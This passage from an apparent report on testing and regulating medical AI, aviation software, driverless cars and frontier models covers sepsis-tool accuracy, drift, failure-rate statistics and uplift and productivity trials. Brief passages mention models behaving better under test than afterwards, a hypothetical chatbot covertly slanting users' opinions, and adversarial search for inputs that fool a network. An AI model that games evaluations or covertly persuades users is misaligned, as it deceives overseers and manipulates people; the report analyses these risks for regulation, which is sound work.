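The outside evaluation that Ayers, Desai and Smith cited was a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, which University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The software raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised alerts in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, so its specificity was about 83%. As with the X-ray software, the share of alerts that are correct also depends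 on prevalence, here the share of stays that involve sepsis:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 6.6%, this gives 0.022 ÷ (0.022 + 0.159), or about 12%. In every 1,000 stays, staff would see about 22 correct alerts and 159 false ones. Even if the software had caught every case of sepsis with the same specificity, 71% of its alerts would still have been false, because stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by 14 to one.

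Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company pointed to 183 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged but doctors had not treated promptly. This is a potential benefit, although staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts for each of those patients. The Michigan researchers accepted that Epic had done its own analysis correctly but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic.

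One reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model's accuracy was no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

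The model did not go through FDA clearance, although people often cite it as a failure of FDA regulation. MedTech Dive reported that the first AI sepsis tool the FDA authorised was another company's product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, and that hospitals were already using tools the agency had not reviewed. The episode therefore shows the limits of a developer's own validation, but it is not evidence of how well the 510(k) route works.

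FDA clearance would not necessarily have prevented the false alarms either. The FDA has since cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 90%, far better than Epic's original. But in a population where about 3% of patients had sepsis, only 11.7% of the tool's flags were correct, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which was higher than the original's at every site and consistent with Epic's own figures. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases,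 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

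Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives. Some evidence suggests that the original helped in one setting. Epic (2021) described an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. The study was randomised and took place in an emergency department, where the warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the benefit may owe as much to the pharmacists as to the model. Still, an accuracy test can understate a tool's value as well as overstate it.

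### Performance drift

A device's performance can also deteriorate without any change to its code. Changes in patients, clinical practice, data or hospital equipment can cause this drift, according to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025). If a hospital buys new X-ray machines that produce sharper images, the imaginary software may start to mistake ordinary blood vessels for tumours. If the department starts to see younger patients, cancer will be rarer and a larger share of the flags will be false.

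Hospitals can easily monitor some signs of drift. The software normally flags about 6% of X-rays, so if that rate jumped to 12%, the hospital would know within days that something had changed, though not what. Sensitivity is much harder to monitor, because the hospital has to find out which patients had cancer.

The numbers at a single hospital are also small. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays and 100 cancers a year would have 25 cancers in three months. The software should catch 22 or 23 of them at 90% sensitivity and 20 at 80%, but chance could easily shift the count by two. If forty such hospitals pooled their three-month results, the software should catch 900 of 1,000 cancers at 90% sensitivity and 800 at 80%, and chance would rarely shift the total by more than 20. But pooling reveals a drop in sensitivity only if it affects many hospitals. If sensitivity fell to 80% at one hospital and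 stayed the same at the others, the total would drop by only two or three.

Such local differences are common. The original sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

A tool can also affect the data that hospitals use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for infection). An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the prediction could then count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

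The FDA is still working out how to measure drift. In a 2025 request, it asked hospitals and companies which metrics they use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls, and it acknowledged that retrospective tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in use. The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI devices described ways to match monitoring to risk and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had hired it to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. Two weeks earlier, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and its chief executive gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

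### Surveillance instead of more proof before release

Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use in 2026, according to Harvey (2026) in *Sharp focus*. Coleman and Pencina, writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argue in detail for this shift. They would keep the FDA's existing review and add surveillance afterwards, instead of demanding more extensive proof beforehand.

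The proposed scheme covers devices that could seriously harm patients and can give different outputs for the same input. If a device adapts as it collects data, hospitals would periodically rerun the manufacturer's original tests, less often if the results stayed stable. If the variation is built into the program, software would search patients' records for errors and signs of decline. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary results in a shared registry. Participation would be voluntary, partly because the FDA has said that its power to order such studies is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand them much.

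The case for surveillance is strong where a problem cannot appear before release. A trial cannot test a device on X-ray machines that do not exist yet, and a longer review would delay useful devices without showing how well they will work with new equipment. Targeting surveillance also matters to hospitals with little money. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that rural hospitals lack the resources for monitoring.

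But Coleman and Pencina's scheme is poorly targeted. It seems to exclude the original Epic model, which was a fixed formula that always gave the same score for the same data. Rerunning a manufacturer's tests would also miss most drift. The X-ray software would find the same 90 cancers in the same stored images every year, however badly it handled images from the hospital's new machines. Coleman and Pencina would also let hospitals supply their own data for further tests, which matters more for detecting drift than repeating the original test.

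A more basic difficulty is that surveillance usually has no comparison group. It can show that a tool has become less accurate, but not that patients would have done just as well without it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* reports that acting on alerts from Bayesian Health's tool can reduce deaths from sepsis in hospital by 18%. But staff decide which alerts to act on, so the patients they respond to quickly may differ from the others, as the patients examined with the AI stethoscope did. To find out whether such a tool saves lives, a regulator still needs a controlled trial, or at least a rollout in which hospitals get the tool in random order.

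Surveillance can replace some proof before release when errors are found quickly and hospitals can easily switch the tool off. In practice, switching a tool off is often slow. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. They suggested clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data, which would make the company responsible for acting. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without sending alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

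## How much testing rare failures require

Regulators want proof, before an airliner carries passengers, that a catastrophic failure of its flight controls is extremely unlikely. They don't want to rely on monitoring after release to find faults. Testing alone could provide that proof only if the system ran for a very long time without such a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures in n trials, they can't conclude that p is zero, but they can rule out values of p that would have made a clean run unlikely. At 95% confidence, the highest value they cannot rule out is the one that gives a clean run a 5% chance:

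(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who run n trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 300 such trials, that limit is about 1%. If the system fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and testers need about 470 trials to support the same 1% claim. These are the minimum numbers for limiting one system's failure rate, and they do not include a comparison group, as sample sizes for trials of benefit do.

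The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that nobody changes the system partway through, and that testers recognise every failure. For example, if a car's automatic brakes pass three hundred tests on sunny afternoons, that is little evidence of how well they work in snow.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

US and European aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the life of an aircraft type. In their guidance, this means about one failure per billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the number comes from. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, then none of 100 possible failures should occur in those 10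 million hours. Each one can therefore happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years, and a thousand units would take about 340 years.

Two papers made this problem widely known in 1993. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

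In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s), so the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again. After a clean test of 1,000 hours, the chance of a further million hours without failure is about 0.1%. Much higher confidence would have to come from something other than the test.

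Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain longest cause failures least often. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and ruling that out would require another long test.

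Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attributed this partly to some inputs being hard for everybody. Three versions may still be safer than one, but feasible testing cannot show that they are safe enough.

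Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that this helps, but the reliability claim then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. For example, if a simulator never produces a blocked sensor, even a billion hours of simulation won't show how the system responds to one.

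### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators still set the billion-hour target for aircraft systems, but for the software they rely mainly on process evidence and do not ask for a measured failure rate. The process follows DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA. The manufacturer first works out what would happen to the aircraft if each piece of software failed, then assigns that software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells manufacturers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and to produce the records that prove it.

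The number of objectives rises with the severity of the failure. DO-178B, the earlier version that DO-178C extends, had 28 objectives for level D, 57 for level C, 65 for level B and 66 for level A. They cover plans, reviews, tests and control of changes, and engineers must trace every requirement to the code and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the checking. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the software releases a brake only when the wheels are turning and the pilot has moved a lever, the tests must show that either condition can prevent the release by itself.

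It isn't obvious why more checking of this kind should produce a particular failure rate. The regulator's target is a probability, but the objectives are all about whether the code is correct. Rushby's answer was to treat the checks as evidence that the software might be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The chance of failure is then at most:

(chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if it is imperfect)

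More checking lowers the chance that the software is imperfect, and ordinary testing lowers the chance that imperfect software fails. Rushby judged from recent incidents that aircraft software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If testing could hold the chance of failure in imperfect software to one in 1,000, the process would need to reduce the chance of imperfection only to one in 10,000 to explain that record. That is a respectable achievement for a process, but much less demanding than one in a billion.

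A process's past successes can't supply the missing evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, that is about 95%. Even that figure holds only if the next product is like the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two pieces of software are.

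### How much credit the process deserves

Aircraft software has a very good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, and *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported much the same when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Even so, there are too few flying hours to show that the software meets the target. Rushby's slides, *Explaining Certification*, note that 100 million hours of operation by the Airbus A320 family, with no catastrophic software failure, support a claim of only about one failure per 100 million hours.

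In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Osepchuk's *Safety-Critical Software* treats the crashes as failures of safety-critical software. But Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still states that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard, citing Rushby's 2011 article, which predates both crashes.

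Their statement is defensible only on a narrow definition of software failure. The 737 MAX software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. Rushby had already found that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C mainly checks that code matches its requirements, and it seems to do that well, but it gives much less protection when the requirements are wrong.

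The standard's contribution is also hard to separate from everything else that makes flying safe. A few experienced companies build most aircraft systems, new models resemble old ones, and investigators study every accident. Pilots also rescue aircraft from software faults. In 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched violently after a unit that supplies flight data failed, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. There is also no comparison group, because no airline flies a similar fleet with software developed some other way.

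Daniels found no public data on how many defects remain in software at any of the levels. He cited an earlier analysis that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B code, but the two levels differ by only one objective, so a large difference would have been surprising. He proposed an experiment in which separate teams would verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found. He warned that without such evidence, companies trying to save money could drop a step that matters.

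The record is therefore strong evidence that the aviation industry, with its pilots, investigators and slow pace of change, produces safe software, but much weaker evidence that another industry would get the same result by adopting the standard.

### Driverless cars

Fatal car crashes are rare per mile driven, but far more common than catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, so testers might be able to measure their rate. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were at least that safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take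 about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Ten years later, one company has almost reached that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes these comparisons with human drivers, counting crashes whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
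|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's mileage does not satisfy RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. It also leaves out freeways, while RAND's figure comes from all American roads. And the miles span years of software updates, so the current version has driven only a fraction of them.

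But Waymo's record on serious crashes is informative because the difference from human drivers is so large. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes could plausibly occur by chance even if the expected count were nearly nine, but nine would still be about 85% below the human benchmark.

The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo has to report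 even minor contact, but the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city.

Local benchmarks also vary greatly. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. San Francisco may well be harder to drive in, but any error in its benchmark would strongly affect the reported reduction.

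An outside study found a smaller advantage for Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

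Critics have disputed the data as well as the benchmarks. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. That limits what anyone can conclude about country roads or cities Waymo has not yet entered.

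Another problem is that the benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Comparing against it overstates the real benefit of each trip if most passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver and a newer car, and understates it if they would have driven home drunk.

None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for the cities as a group, since Waymo and IIHS used different measures and both found far fewer crashes. This is outcome-based evidence, although the trips were not randomly assigned. Regulators could not have required it before release, because the cars had to drive on public roads to produce it.

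### A proposal to certify failure rates in advance

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, criticize AI laws for requiring acceptable risk without defining how much risk is acceptable, as with the EU AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. Under their scheme, an authority would first publicly set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the domain of inputs over which the system must meet it. The developer would then run a statistical test before release, and the system would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was within the limit.

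Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to spot pedestrians in camera images. The authority might set a limit of one failure per billion hours and a domain that includes glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. It would then divide the permitted risk among those conditions according to how often cars meet them. A method called RoMA tests the network one image at a time:

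1. The tester takes an image in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian and creates many random variations of it within the domain, such as different amounts of glare.
2. The network processes each variation, and the tester records its highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may bring them closer to one.
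4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates how often a random variation would push the wrong answer's score past the point of failure.

A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images and averages the results. It then adds a margin, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, in case the sample was unrepresentative.

The scheme has three advantages. Someone in authority would have to say openly how many failures are acceptable. The tester doesn't need to see inside the network, so a regulator could repeat the test and catch a false claim. The developer could also run the same test again after an update.

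But RoMA relies heavily on the bell curve to estimate failures too rare to appear among the variations it tried. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 scores will seldom contain anything much beyond three, so it can show that the curve fits near the middle but provides almost no evidence about whether it fits at six. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of 5%, but an error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

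The assumption fails for some systems. When researchers inserted random typing errors into text for language models, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation. In such cases, Levy and Perl would either narrow the domain until the scores fit or test every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems. Narrowing the domain may make the scores fit by excluding the inputs that cause problems.

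The safety margin brings back the problem that Butler and Finelli described. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the error in an average below t with 99% confidence requires about ln(100) ÷ (2t²) images. If t is one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample in advance, but they don't give this figure or report a measured failure rate for the braking system. They also switch from a limit per hour to a limit per image without converting it. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every image the system got wrong counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times as strict.

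A certificate would also cover only the chosen domain. If the authority left out snow, the car would need another system to detect it and slow down or stop the car. Even within the domain, the test starts from images that the network already gets right. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect light could still score well if glare and scratches rarely changed its correct answers. The authority would need a separate accuracy test to catch that.

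RoMA estimates how often random variations cause a failure, as aviation engineers do for parts that wear out. It deliberately excludes attackers, who don't choose variations at random. If one pattern of stickers in a billion makes the network miss a pedestrian, random variation may never produce it, but someone who can query the network repeatedly may be able to search for it. A very low rate of random failure therefore gives little assurance about a system that people have a reason to attack.

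Levy and Perl call their certificate outcome-based because it specifies what a system must be able to do instead of how a company must build it. In this report's terms, it is performance evidence because it measures how often a network gives wrong answers in a defined domain. A braking system could pass and still not prevent injuries if drivers who trusted it paid less attention to the road. Finding out whether it prevented injuries would require comparing crashes with and without the system.

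## Comparative trials for frontier models

Researchers can check whether automatic brakes prevent injuries because a brake does one job and a crash is easy to recognise. A frontier model is harder to test this way because the same release may help a programmer find a bug, a student write an essay and a fraudster write scam messages to pensioners. To run a drug-style trial, researchers would have to choose a comparator, participants and an endpoint, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

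### Compared with what, in whom and on which outcome

A trial can compare a new model with the previous one, just as some drug trials compare a new treatment with the existing one. This measures what the release adds. A trial against no AI would also count benefits that many of the new model's prospective users already get from an older model.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide an increase in harm that builds up over several models. Suppose each of five successive models makes people 20% more likely to succeed at a dangerous task than the model before it. A trial of ordinary size would probably miss a 20% difference, so all five might pass. Yet people using the fifth would be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as likely to succeed as people using the model before the first. Chains of 510(k) predicates have a similar weakness.

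The right participants for a trial also depend on the question. Researchers can test a claimed benefit on ordinary users. To study misuse, they have to use volunteers, because they can't recruit people who plan to misuse a model, and they must guess how much skill, time and determination real offenders would have.

Randomised studies of learning show how much a trial's result depends on the outcome it measures. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports that, in a study of more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT improved the assignment they handed in. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 1,222 participants AI help with problems such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, then removed it after about ten minutes. Those participants did better at first, but without the AI they did worse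 and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues measured the final grades of 2,379 undergraduates. In sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The estimate across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations and statistically weaker.

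These studies tested different products, so their results don't contradict each other. But a regulator might approve a study aid if it judged the quality of students' assignments, and reject it if it judged what the students could do without the aid. If an assignment is meant to teach, its quality is only a surrogate endpoint for learning.

A regulator could make the choices easier by approving particular uses instead of whole models. The AI Now Institute, which brought together specialists in drug regulation and AI policy, concluded that the FDA's methods translate best to applications, where someone can test whether the product is safe and works. A chatbot for heart failure patients is one such application. The institute thought it might be impossible to identify all the possible harms of the underlying general model in advance.

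### What drug approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines which conditions make drug approval workable and how far frontier models meet them. It defines approval regulation as the combined power to make a firm test its product and then to decide, based on the results, whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Firms run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. They also want approval for later products, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

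A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so regulators can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model's customers can retrain it on their own data or connect it to other software, and either change can make it more dangerous. It isn't clear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. If one customer reports a harm, the regulator may not know whether another customer's version could cause it too.

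Few people would want to steal a drug that was abandoned after failing its trials, but a thief could copy and use an AI model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether some kinds of development, such as a large training run, should need approval. No comparative trial could inform that decision, because there would not yet be a model to test.

Drug regulators also have a good idea of what might go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. With AI, people can describe some possible harms but cannot give them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators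 ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also behave better during a test than afterwards, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in both settings.

Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patient who takes it, so researchers can count them in a trial. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who may never have used the model, so a trial that followed only users would miss them. Such harms can also cross borders. Carpenter and Ezell thought common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs, since a strict regulator can't fully protect its public from a model released in another country.

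Carpenter and Ezell's two greatest concerns were enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Regulators struggle to enforce testing even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cited a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers face much less scrutiny than drug companies or banks. Data centres might be able to report very large training runs, but that would not reveal every small team that modifies an existing model.

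The two left open the possibility that approval could work for AI. US drug regulation began without a general power to block new drugs. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacologists and statisticians had developed better ways to test drugs. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to decide which tests to require.

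Surrogate endpoints are another part of drug approval that might carry over. Regulators often accept a change in tumour growth as evidence that a cancer drug works, and this change appears long before a difference in survival. A similar measure would be very useful to AI regulators, who need to act before a catastrophe happens. But cancer researchers can test their surrogate by checking whether drugs that shrink tumours also prolong lives, and no such check is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledged that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from, which weakens the case for starting with light rules and learning from experience.

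### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have already tried measuring how well untrained people do safe laboratory work with a model's help, as a surrogate for the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. This is an uplift trial, which randomly assigns people to do a task with or without a model and compares the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks for eight weeks, without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The researchers preregistered the primary endpoint, completion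 of three core tasks, and the assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. One of the trial's organisers wrote for METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it. By early 2025, an OpenAI model had already outscored 94% of virologists on a test of troubleshooting in their own specialities.

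Accuracy tests with human participants can be just as misleading. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who answered written questions and did computer-based biology tasks. The novices were about four times as accurate with models as without them, though less accurate than the models alone. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap between medical chatbots and their users. People who can pass a written test with a model's help may still be unable to do the physical work.

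Hong and colleagues' trial had too few successes, nine in total, to show whether the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success more than twice as likely or cut its likelihood to about a quarter. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate also included no effect.

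A drug company with such an imprecise result would have failed, because it has to show that its product works. But a developer trying to show that its model adds no danger has an incentive to run a small trial, which will probably find no significant difference. A regulator could correct this by setting a limit on the acceptable increase in successes and requiring a non-inferiority test, as in the MASAI breast screening trial.

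Such a trial would need many more people. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed with or without AI, and the regulator wants to rule out a doubling. Researchers would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling it out, six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Allowing anything up to a doubling may also be too generous for a skill that could contribute to mass deaths.

The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. It concluded that future trials could find a larger effect. The trial is therefore not evidence that current models give novices no help.

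### Persuasion

Researchers can study persuasion more cheaply because they can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. Hong and colleagues named political persuasion as a subject on which randomised trials of AI have already been informative. A regulator who required such a trial would still have to decide which kind of persuasion to test.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot covertly argues against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up. After eight weeks, their average opinion has moved by 2 percentage points. In another group, the chatbot argues openly, and average opinion moves by 20 percentage points after a single conversation.

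Both results could be accurate, because a person in a debate hears a whole argument, while a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet may never mention economic policy. The 20 points would show what the chatbot can do when it has someone's attention, and the 2 points would be closer to the effect of a company quietly biasing an everyday assistant. The AI stethoscope's reach was similarly limited.

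The open conversation would be more relevant to a regulator who wanted to know whether campaigns could use a model to win over voters, and the covert version to one who feared that a developer might secretly slant its product. Neither result would answer both questions. The covert test would also cover only one policy and one way of hiding the persuasion, and a chatbot that steered people towards the subject might have more effect.

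### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's trials of software developers show how quickly a result can go out of date. The first used data from February to June 2025. Experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were an estimated 4% faster, and their interval also included no effect.

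The researchers did not trust these figures, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some developers would not join a trial that made them do half their work without it. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

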